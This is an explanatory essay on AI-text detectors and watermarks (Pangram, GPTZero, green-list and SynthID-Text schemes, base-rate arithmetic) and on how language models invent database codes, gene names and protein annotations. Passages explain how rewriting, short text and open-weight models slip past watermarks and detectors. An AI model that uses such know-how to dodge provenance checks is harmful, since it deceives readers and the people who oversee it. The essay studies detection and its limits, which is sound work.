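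All this assumes that software can recognize AI-written text, which it can do in two main ways. A detector examines the finished text and needs nobody's cooperation. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the model's maker puts into the word choices, so it requires the maker's cooperation but not the poster's. Companies could also keep a copy of everything their models write and compare posts against it, but *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) points out that this would mean storing everybody's conversations.

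### How a detector learns

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model scores each word by how likely it was to come next, and a high average suggests that a model wrote the text, because models favor likely words. Binoculars, a free detector, refines this by comparing the predictions of two models. The weakness of measuring predictability is that people who write plainly or have a small English vocabulary also choose likely words.

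The leading commercial detectors learn from examples instead. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes the training of Pangram, a detector that conferences and journals now use. Its developers start with human texts and have language models write a "mirror" of each one, with closely matching content. A human comment about lactase, for example, would be paired with a machine-written comment about lactase. Because the topics match, the program has to learn to tell the two apart by their wording.

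Most of these pairs are easy, so the program soon stops improving. The developers then run it on a much larger pool of human writing and collect the texts it wrongly flags. They add these to the training set, each with a new mirror, and train again. The second round focuses on human writing that resembles a chatbot's, which probably explains much of Pangram's low false-positive rate.

### What independent tests found

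Vendors advertise nearly perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists their claims, including 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.39% overall accuracy for GPTZero.

Some outside tests come close. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, first tested both detectors on 200 human texts, from research abstracts to Reddit posts, and on newly generated text from recent models. Neither detector flagged a human text or missed an AI one, though with only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. Originality.ai caught a larger share of the AI text, but it also flagged more of the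 human text.

The most informative test gave less favorable results. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT existed. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then expanded them into a new abstract. The claims therefore came from people and the wording from a model, much as when a writer gives rough notes to a chatbot.

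Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts (0.02%). But the share of rewrites that it labeled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, which anyone can download and run. Pangram also missed a larger share of rewrites in the health sciences (45.2%) than in the social sciences (26.5%). These results are for version 3.3.2, which Pangram retired at the end of September 2026, and its successor may perform differently.

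To find out why detectors miss some models, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own, each set to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. Detectors trained only on rewrites from the same company's earlier models usually did well, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The vocabulary of those two models differed most from that of their predecessors. Retraining only partly solves the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors, together they falsely flagged about one human abstract in eight. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 models kept false flags below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

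Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and Nathan Sanders are more pessimistic. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), they doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human writing from machine writing. The 99.9% figure suggests that detection still works, at least for whole abstracts. The more immediate problem is that a detector can go out of date overnight, and a platform may not notice because nobody complains about the posts it misses.

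Text that mixes human and AI writing is harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero when it counted only the "AI" label. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" counted too. GPTZero's rose only a little with that change, but about tenfold when the study also accepted less confident verdicts. A forum can ignore the "mixed" label if it only wants to catch pasted answers, but it needs that label to catch heavy redrafting. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after testing detectors on reviews that people had written and models had polished.

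Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier work that found more false flags on writing by non-native English speakers, and Dathathri and colleagues mention the same risk. The low false-flag rates from 2026 don't show that newer detectors have fixed this problem. Nakajima and Mizuno used abstracts that had gone through a journal's editorial process, and they broke down Pangram's misses by discipline but not its false flags by first language. Even with an average of one false flag in 5,000, the rate could be much higher for non-native speakers who post unedited comments in English.

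### When half the flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the posts it flags, because human posts may vastly outnumber AI-written ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and a platform runs it on 10,000 posts. If 1,000 of them are AI-written, it flags 950 of those and 90 of the 9,000 human posts, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 100 are AI-written, it flags 95 of those and 99 human posts, so more than half of the flagged posts are human-written.

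| Posts that are AI-written | False-positive rate | AI-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 95 | 2 | 98% |

The last row uses the false-positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram on PNAS abstracts. It shows that a platform with little AI-written text should put avoiding false positives ahead of catching every AI-written post. The result depends heavily on whether that rate also holds for two paragraphs about milk.

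Errors also accumulate over a person's posts, as the study of admissions essays found when it grouped essays by applicant. At a 1% false-positive rate, someone who writes 100 comments has about a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because people keep the same style. A few regular commenters would then be wrongly flagged repeatedly, while most would never be.

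Readers learn much less from a missing label. Suppose 10% of posts come from Muse-Glimmer and Pangram misses four in five of them. About 8% of the unlabeled posts would still be AI-written, so a reader who assumed that a person wrote every unlabeled post would be wrong almost as often as before the scan.

### How a watermark works

With a watermark, the software doesn't have to guess from style. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that is simple enough to work through by hand. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The watermarking software steps in just before each choice:

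1. It turns the previous token into a number by a fixed formula and uses that number to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ, for example a quarter.
3. The model scores every possible next token as usual, and the software adds a small bonus to the score of each green one.
4. The software picks the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, and returns to the first step with a new pair of lists.

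Readers don't notice the watermark, because the green and red lists change at every token and the bonus for green tokens only matters where several words would fit. After "Barack", the model will write "Obama" even if "Obama" is on the red list. But anyone who knows the formula can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens, without access to the model.

Someone who has never heard of the lists will still pick green tokens by luck. In a text of T tokens, they would pick about γT. The test is whether the actual number, G, is too far above that to be luck:

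z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is how much their number typically varies by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text watermarked if z is above 4, which should happen by chance for about three in 100,000 human-written texts.

If 25% of tokens would be green by chance (γ = 0.25) and a watermark raises that share to 45%, a 200-token text averages 90 green tokens, compared with 50 by chance. The standard deviation is about 6.1, so z is 40/6.1, or about 6.5, which is far above the threshold. A 25-token text would average 11.25 green tokens, compared with 6.25 by chance, and z is only about 2.3. Roughly one in a hundred human comments of that length would score that high by chance.

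The surplus grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance variation grows only with its square root. On these numbers, z reaches 4 at 75 tokens, or very roughly 55 words. The constructed milk comment has about 75 words, and perhaps 120 tokens because of all its codes, so it would score about 5 and get caught. A reply of two short sentences would escape. (The EU's rule on marking AI output makes an exception for "very short text", according to Information Age.)

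A larger bonus for green tokens would make the watermark easier to detect. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 28 of 36 tokens were green, compared with the nine expected by chance. But a larger bonus also makes the model more likely to choose words it would otherwise have passed over, which can make the writing worse.

A watermark needs enough text, and it also needs places where the model can choose between words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model write 200-token passages and detected 98.4% of them. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, typically because the model was repeating memorized text. This is a problem for science commentary, which is full of facts that only one word can express. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the title of Newton's *Principia* as an example. The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark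 can't influence the choice.

Fabrications may be an exception. Once a model has begun to write rs4988235, only one next digit is right at each step, but an invented gene name has no correct next letter or digit. The false details in the milk comment might therefore carry more of the watermark than the true ones. This is only an inference from how the method works, and a handful of tokens would be too few to decide the result.

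### Google's SynthID-Text

The version now in wide use, SynthID-Text, comes from Google DeepMind. It also relies on a hidden preference that depends on the preceding words, but it replaces the bonus with a tournament. Dathathri and colleagues illustrate it with three rounds. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a random seed. It then draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times among the eight.

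The seed gives every candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, the software compares candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and breaks ties at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the scores and averages them. Watermarked text tends to score higher than other text. The experiments generally used 30 rounds, which leave more evidence in each token than three would.

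Unlike a fixed bonus, this design keeps every word exactly as likely as it was without the watermark, averaged over all possible seeds, as long as each match has two candidates. Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' quality ratings. It then added the watermark to Gemini.

Developers who use Gemini have had trouble finding out where else Google's SynthID watermark applies. In a 2026 thread on Google's forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a small European game company asked about text that its software requests directly from Gemini. A staff member said that such text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one, but later said that the text did have one.

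Anthropic watermarks text worldwide with its own version of SynthID-Text. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that carry the watermark, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI is moving more cautiously. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, it calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company planned to start marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, while developers elsewhere could opt in. Under that plan, a ChatGPT user in Ohio who asked for a reply about lactase would get unmarked text.

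OpenAI's test detects about 80% of 200-token passages when set to a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is much higher than three in 100,000, so the base-rate problem returns. If 1% of posts were AI-written, all by ChatGPT and all watermarked, only about 45% of flagged posts would be AI-written. A platform would do better with a stricter threshold, although it would miss more AI-written posts.

Forums mostly cannot use these watermarks today. Google's staff say that no public tool can check text from its hosted models, and Google DeepMind invites people to upload images, video or audio on its *Google SynthID* page. Anthropic offers its text detector to some businesses and to eligible organizations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them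 (Yet)* that much of what Claude writes carries a signal most people cannot check.

Wider access wouldn't produce one test for all AI-written text either. Anthropic's key detects only Claude's watermark, so a forum would have to run every company's detector on every post. It might also have to calibrate some of them for its own subject. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper proposing a rival watermark, reports that a trained detector for SynthID-Text got sharply worse on kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

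### What pasting removes, and what downloading allows

Images and documents can carry provenance data, a signed record attached to the file that shows which tool made or edited it. The common standard is C2PA, and Anthropic, for example, attaches such a record to image files that Claude produces. OpenAI notes in its guidance on images that these records generally give more context than a watermark, though a watermark may survive more changes to the file.

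A signed record doesn't help with blog comments, because it is attached to the file, and someone who pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into a comment box copies only the text. The record is lost even if the commenter isn't trying to hide anything. A watermark survives copying because it is a pattern in the words themselves.

But a watermark depends on who runs the model. SynthID-Text works when software picks the next word, a step that Google and Anthropic control on their own servers. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a good enough computer can run the model and control that step. Schneier and Sanders observe that highly capable models can already run on a laptop. Some researchers have tried to train a watermark into the weights, but Google's and Anthropic's systems don't work that way.

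Detectors are supposed to catch text that carries no watermark, but Pangram missed Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model, most often. Rewriting the text also weakens both watermarks and detectors. Platform labels are therefore likely to work best on people who paste in a well-known chatbot's answer without thinking. Such people may well post most undisclosed AI-written comments, including careless ones with invented genes, but the labels are less likely to catch anyone determined to deceive.

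### Contesting a flag

People accused of plagiarism can look at the passage they supposedly copied, but people accused of using AI have only a detector's score. An author might show earlier drafts, as Buck did on LessWrong, but few people keep drafts of a comment. A watermark test is better in principle because its false-positive rate can be calculated. The accused author still can't repeat the test, because the company holds the key.

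Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one track in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. If Pangram did as well there as on the PNAS abstracts, the expected number of human-written papers among the 178 is below one. That error rate is defensible for a conference, but it would be little comfort to an author whose paper was wrongly rejected and who had to prove it.

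A correct flag can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the case of press officers who write their own releases and use Claude only to clean up or translate them. According to Anthropic, if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it chooses so few words that the watermark may not register. If Claude translates the text, it chooses every word, and the translation carries a watermark. A comment that the biochemist in São Paulo wrote in Portuguese and had Claude translate would therefore test the same as a pasted answer. Anthropic says the test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

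Platforms can reduce these problems by wording a label as a probability, showing it without hiding the post, and letting the author add an explanation beside it. A volunteer moderator could handle a few appeals a month, but under the conditions in the table's second row, there would be 99 false flags for every 10,000 posts. This is why the false-positive rate matters so much for small forums.

### One company's verdict

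Whether a post gets a label can depend on which detector the platform uses. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 it had labeled human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. This doesn't show which detector was right, but those 108 articles would be labeled on a site that used Pangram and not on one that used GPTZero.

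If every site bought the same detector, their labels would be consistent, but they would also share its mistakes. NeurIPS and the journal *PNAS Nexus* both use Pangram already. Someone whose natural style wrongly triggers the detector would be flagged wherever they wrote, and each new flag would look like independent confirmation. An update to the detector could also change the label on an old post that nobody had edited.

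Schneier and Sanders suggest that outlets wanting only human writing will have to limit submissions to authors they trust not to use AI. Those outlets would no longer depend on a vendor, but they would again depend on authors' honesty. The limit would also close comment threads to newcomers.

Outsiders have trouble confirming even that a watermark is present. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by repeatedly having the model copy a number and then choose one of four words, usually fruits. A watermark should make the word it chooses most often depend on the digits just before it. The standard version of this test found no sign of a watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

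A redesigned test did find such a pattern in Fable, and none in two other Claude models that Anthropic hadn't yet watermarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, which broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unwatermarked model from another company also showed a shift of about the same size. Desyatirikov therefore recorded the result as inconclusive. After Anthropic added watermarks to the other two Claude models, one of them showed a similar pattern, so a watermark is the more likely explanation. A forum moderator can't realistically repeat these tests, and would have to trust the company that the watermark exists and that it is in the comment about milk.

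## How models invent codes, genes and protein annotations

Telling readers that a model wrote a comment helps them only if models make mistakes that people mostly don't. Jung, who wanted reviewers to know when a model had written a paper, thinks models do make such mistakes. Turner thinks people get references and statistics wrong at least as often as AI does. For codes and gene names, the evidence supports Jung's view that models make a different kind of mistake, but how often they make it depends heavily on the model and whether it looked anything up.

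### One digit at a time

A model that doesn't search writes a code one token at a time, as it writes a sentence, rather than retrieving it from a database. For example, the Gene Ontology code for lactase activity is GO:0000016. The model will get the format right, because every such code in its training data had the same one. But nothing about lactase suggests 0000016 over 0000017, so to learn the digits the model needs training data in which the term and the code appear together, probably many times. Without that, it can still produce seven digits that look just as plausible.

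Gene symbols are easier for models than codes because they usually abbreviate something, as TP53 abbreviates "tumor protein p53". In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on samples that ranged from common terms to rare ones. The model gave the right gene symbol for 95.3% of proteins, but the right code for only 35.6% of Gene Ontology terms and 8.8% of terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a controlled vocabulary of signs of disease such as tremor. The researchers also gave a smaller model extra training on some of the pairs of names and identifiers. This improved its answers on other pairs only for gene symbols, which makes sense if symbols follow a pattern and codes have to be memorized one by one.

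The same pattern probably makes invented genes more convincing. LACTR7, from the constructed comment about milk, looks like an abbreviation of "lactase receptor", so the name seems to describe the gene, while a made-up GO code just looks like a number.

Models also get few chances to memorize codes, because scientists rarely write them down. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for nearly 19,000 HPO terms. The average term appeared about 31,000 times and its code about once. In their tests of two models, signs that a code was in use predicted whether a model would find the right code far better than the term's length or place in the hierarchy did. Curators have never used about 40% of HPO terms to describe a disease, and for those terms the models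 found the right code 0.3% of the time.

An earlier study of four older models, *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024), had found much the same. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of web pages containing both a term and its code. Between 5% and 62% of the distinct codes a model produced didn't exist, depending on the model and the vocabulary.

In their Gene Ontology tests, GPT-4 gave the right code for only 12.7% of terms, yet just 9.6% of its distinct codes were invented. The vocabulary has about 43,000 terms, and its seven-digit codes allow ten million numbers, so digits chosen at random would almost never match a real code. GPT-4 was evidently reusing codes from its training data and attaching them to the wrong terms. More than 92% of its wrong answers were real codes for other terms, so checking only whether each code exists would have missed those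 errors.

### Why the model doesn't leave a blank

A model that lacks a code may make one up instead of saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern, and birthdays are their main example. Einstein's birthday comes up constantly, so a model learns it, but other people's may appear only once, in an obituary. They proved that after this stage the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appeared once, the model should get at least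 roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts a model saw only once in training indicates how many it never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next bird will be a species new to the log is about one in five. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in a model's training data, many others are probably missing from it. Because the model has learned to imitate text in which people state birthdays confidently, it gives confident answers for the missing ones too.

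For facts without a pattern, the formal result is that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, N is the number of training examples, and sr is the share of those examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. The term m is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, and ordinary training keeps it small.

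For birthdays m is 364, so the second term lowers the bound by only about half a percentage point. For a seven-digit code m is nearly ten million, so the second term is almost zero. With 100 million training examples, the third term lowers the bound by about one and a half points. Kalai and colleagues didn't study biological codes, but HPO codes, which appear in the literature about once on average, are close to the kind of fact they had in mind.

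The result doesn't make fabrication inevitable, because a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never be wrong. The bound applies to a model that imitates its training text faithfully, and companies train their models further after that stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

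"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by guessing (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it would do better not to answer, which scores zero.

Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells models, so it is convenient for the company if the fault lies with tests that everyone uses. Companies may also be able to train a model not to guess, even while the tests reward guessing.

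### Hospital codes that could never exist

The best measurement of invented codes in recent models comes from medicine. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign SNOMED CT codes to the medical terms in 272 hospital discharge summaries. The researchers pointed out the terms in some runs and left the models to find them in others.

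When the models worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of all the codes they wrote did not exist in the US release of SNOMED CT. Among distinct codes, the share was between 19% and 55%. The second range is higher because the models repeated a limited set of real codes many times, while most invented codes appeared only once or a few times.

The table covers the runs in which the researchers pointed out the terms, and it counts every code the models wrote.

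| Model | The expected code | A real code, but a different one | No such code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

Real codes used in the wrong place are two to four times as common here as invented ones. They also outnumbered invented ones when GPT-4 worked with the Gene Ontology. Some of the misplaced codes are near misses, because the answer key lists only one code where a doctor might accept several.

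Almost all the invented codes could have been caught without a copy of SNOMED CT. The last digit of every SNOMED code is a check digit, which a fixed formula derives from the digits before it. The code for heart attack, 22298006, has to end in 6, so no edition of SNOMED CT could ever contain 22298007. In the paper's tables, at least 96% of the distinct codes that didn't exist also broke the format rules, nearly always because of the check digit. (The paper's conclusion puts the share at about a third, which doesn't fit its own tables.)

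A model that picked the last digit at random would get it wrong nine times out of ten, so the models had apparently learned what a SNOMED code looks like but not the formula for its last digit, the check digit. A code with an invalid check digit can't be a real code from an old edition, so the model must have invented it. Outdated codes also appeared, but they made up less than 5% of the distinct codes.

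Few of the identifiers in the milk comment have this kind of protection. UniProt codes follow a pattern, so some invented codes, such as Q7LR4X, can be spotted. GO codes and gene symbols have no check digit, and an invented gene symbol in the right style looks like a real one.

The invented codes were concentrated among terms that hospital staff write all the time, especially short blood-count abbreviations such as MCV and RDW. Across all terms, Born and colleagues found almost no link between how common a concept is in hospital notes and how often the models invented a code for it. This can still fit the finding that exposure matters, because doctors who write "MCV" don't write its code beside it. The abbreviation can therefore appear thousands of times in a model's training data and the code hardly ever. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory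 tests, so some of its codes counted as nonexistent were real, and a few were correct for the term.

Most of the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system for the same task. They acknowledge using that system to help write the answer key, so their accuracy figures favor it. Their figure for the share of codes that don't exist is more reliable, because it depends only on SNOMED CT's list of codes.

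A more serious concern is that the test pushed the models to answer. Two of the three prompts without lookup required a code, with no option to decline. The third included an instruction to enter a row of zeros when uncertain, but the results were no better overall. GPT-5.2 had its lowest share of invented distinct codes under that prompt, while both Claude models had higher shares than under the no-decline prompt in which they had to find the terms themselves.

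Lookup made far more difference. In those runs the model first picked out a medical term, software found the five SNOMED entries closest to it in meaning, and the model chose among them. GPT-5.2 invented no codes, and each Claude model invented one. But the models could still choose the wrong real code, and only 16% to 20% of the answers matched the key, not counting near misses.

A chatbot asked about lactase may or may not run a search before answering, and the person asking may not notice which it did. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards guessing.

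### Bacteria that nobody has discovered

Unlike the hospital study, in which models invented codes for real terms, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 made-up species of bacteria in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*. Some of the names were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and others sounded Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*. The hardest combined a real genus with an invented species name, or an invented genus with a real species name. The researchers asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the species wasn't real.

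Overall, 33.6% of the answers claimed at least limited knowledge of a species that doesn't exist, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-5-nano went wrong on 0.5% of the names and GPT-5 on 2.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small downloadable model, went wrong on 92%. A slightly larger Llama model did badly under all three versions of the prompt, with a failure rate of 98% for the shortest, which didn't mention that a name might be fake, and 74% for the longest.

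A claim of limited knowledge is a mild error, and the models didn't have to describe the bacteria. But a model that rates its knowledge of *Solispira lumina* as extensive would probably describe it if asked. The result also suggests that if someone read about LACTR7 and asked another chatbot what else LACTR7 does, GPT-5 would probably reject the name, but a small model running on a laptop might well supply a function.

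The study found some evidence that models overrate their knowledge of real species too. GPT-4 rated its knowledge as extensive for 111 of about 3,900 real species, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so for 1,391. Higher ratings tended to go with more accurate answers, so the ratings are useful to a researcher who asks for them, but a reader of the finished comment never sees them.

### When the genes are real

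Not every early test found fabrication. In *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024) gave three models lists of real human genes and asked what the genes had in common. They then checked every GPT-3.5 term that didn't match the official annotations and found none that were invented. Each term described at least one gene on the list reasonably well, even if a curator would have worded it differently or the Gene Ontology had since dropped it.

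Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4 in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (2024). Four scientists checked 403 sentences it had written about groups of real genes and found support in the literature for every fact in 88% of them. Most of the other sentences speculated about a gene's function, and 15 put a gene in the wrong category. For example, GPT-4 linked the gene WDTC1 to the cell cycle and cell death, but its known role is in forming fat tissue. When the researchers gave GPT-4 unrelated genes picked at random, it declined to name a shared function 87% of the time. Two of the other models they tested were confident about the random lists as well as the real groups.

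These results are consistent with the studies of codes, because the researchers supplied the gene names, so the models had no need to invent any, and the answers were in ordinary words. Joachimiak and colleagues had avoided asking for codes because they knew that GPT models often made up plausible ones. They also found that GPT-3.5 sometimes reported p-values, which measure statistical significance, without having run any test, even when nobody had asked for them.

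A comment that explains in words what LCT does is therefore fairly likely to be right, even if a model wrote it from memory. Errors are more likely when the comment adds a database code, a statistic or the name of an obscure gene, which are the details that make a commenter look like an expert.

### A real code on the wrong protein

A protein annotation can be false even when every name and code in it exists. The best-documented case involves DeepECTransformer, a specialized program rather than a chatbot. It predicts a protein's Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme carries out, from the protein's sequence. Because it picks from existing EC numbers, it can't invent one. Its developers used it to assign functions to more than 450 proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* whose functions were unknown, tested three of the predictions in the laboratory, and published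 the results in *Nature Communications*.

de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, then checked 453 of these predictions one by one. They classed 136 as correct but not new. UniProt already listed the same EC number for 121 of those proteins, in most cases in the very version of the database that the developers had used for training. Another 27 predictions were vaguer than what UniProt already had. That left 290 for the team to judge by hand from the literature and databases, and they concluded that the program mostly failed to make genuinely new predictions and made basic errors of logic that human curators avoid.

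*Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) explains some of these errors for a general audience. The program labeled one protein as an enzyme for making mycothiol, which *E. coli* doesn't make. It also gave the same highly specific function to as many as 12 genes, which is biologically implausible. A curator would notice either problem immediately, because curators know something about the whole bacterium and don't judge each sequence in isolation.

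The critique began with a gene called yciO, which the program gave the same function as a related gene, tsaC. This was one of the three predictions that the developers had confirmed in the laboratory. But de Crécy-Lagard had studied both genes more than a decade earlier. *E. coli* can't live without tsaC even when it has yciO, so yciO can't be doing the same job. According to Thomas, the yciO activity that the developers measured was also more than 10,000 times weaker than that of tsaC. A protein may carry out a reaction in a test tube without being responsible for it in the cell, so even if the milk comment's "direct assays" had been real, they might not have shown what the comment claimed.

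This kind of error is much older than chatbots, which supports Turner. Genes often arise when an existing gene duplicates and one copy takes on a new role. Conventional software that assigns functions by similarity can easily miss the change, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite estimates that it mislabels up to 80% of the members of some protein families. They also cite an estimate that at most 15% of the proteins in UniProt have any link to experimental data. A person who copies a wrong function from a database into a blog comment makes the same mistake as a model that learned it there. Knowing which of them wrote the comment wouldn't help anyone find the error.

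### Theories with their own vocabulary

A different problem arises when someone develops a whole theory with a chatbot. This has happened often enough on LessWrong that in 2025 a user wrote an essay for people who believe they have made a discovery this way, called *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. Such theories can include invented terms. To take a made-up example, a long conversation about milk might end in a theory of "enteric coherence", in which "lactose phase-locking" keeps the "digestive attractor" stable.

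These terms aren't fabrications in the same sense as LACTR7. An invented gene symbol implies an entry on HGNC's list, and anyone can check that it's missing. There is no equivalent check for "enteric coherence", because its author presents it as new. Kalai's explanation doesn't fit either, since the model hasn't failed to recall a true answer. The person may even have coined the term and the model only elaborated on it.

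Models are good at inventing codes, genes and protein annotations because they tend to work with whatever is in the conversation. Joachimiak and colleagues showed this by accident in an experiment meant to find out where GPT-3.5 got its answers. They gave it the symbols of genes that break down sugar, each with a description taken from an unrelated gene. The model summarized the false descriptions and ignored the symbols' real meanings. For the same reason, someone who asks how "lactose phase-locking" affects the "digestive attractor" will probably get a fluent answer. Each answer becomes part of the text that the next one has to fit, so after a few hours the invented vocabulary can seem well established.

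Scientists coin terms all the time, so new vocabulary isn't a bad sign in itself. Hier and colleagues use "ontology deserts" for the parts of a controlled vocabulary whose terms nobody has used to annotate a disease or a protein, and anybody with the same data can repeat the count. A reader can similarly ask what somebody would measure to find out that a person didn't have "enteric coherence". If the only answer uses other terms from the theory, the reader has learned nothing about digestion.

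A label would be more useful here than a check of names and codes, because there are none to look up. Readers would at least know that the fluency and consistent terminology took little effort. But they still wouldn't know whether the theory is wrong, and the person who posted it may believe every word and be happy to answer questions, which would pass LessWrong's test of standing behind the text.

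### What the source tells a reader

Jung's argument works well for codes. A person who gets a code wrong has usually miscopied a real one, and check digits are designed to catch such errors. People rarely make up an eight-digit code. A reader who knows that a model wrote a comment therefore has good reason to check its codes, statistics and obscure names first, and to worry less about its description of a well-known gene.

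People who want AI-written text marked can cite these findings, but the findings call for a more informative mark than most of them propose. The phrase "AI-written" covers both a comment from a model that chose its codes from an official list, which almost eliminates invented codes, and one from a small model that accepts nine out of ten made-up bacteria as real. Naming the model and stating whether it had searched would tell readers much more. TsviBT's argument about testimony doesn't depend on error rates, so it would be unaffected if models stopped inventing codes. But the case for marking text mainly to keep out false genes will probably weaken as lookup becomes routine.

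People who would rather judge the content can point out that a nonexistent code is wrong whoever wrote it. Real codes attached to the wrong thing are harder to catch, because that takes someone who understands the subject. In the hospital table (middle column), these errors were two to four times as common as invented codes. Better models and lookup will probably make this problem worse in one respect, because the remaining errors will look right.

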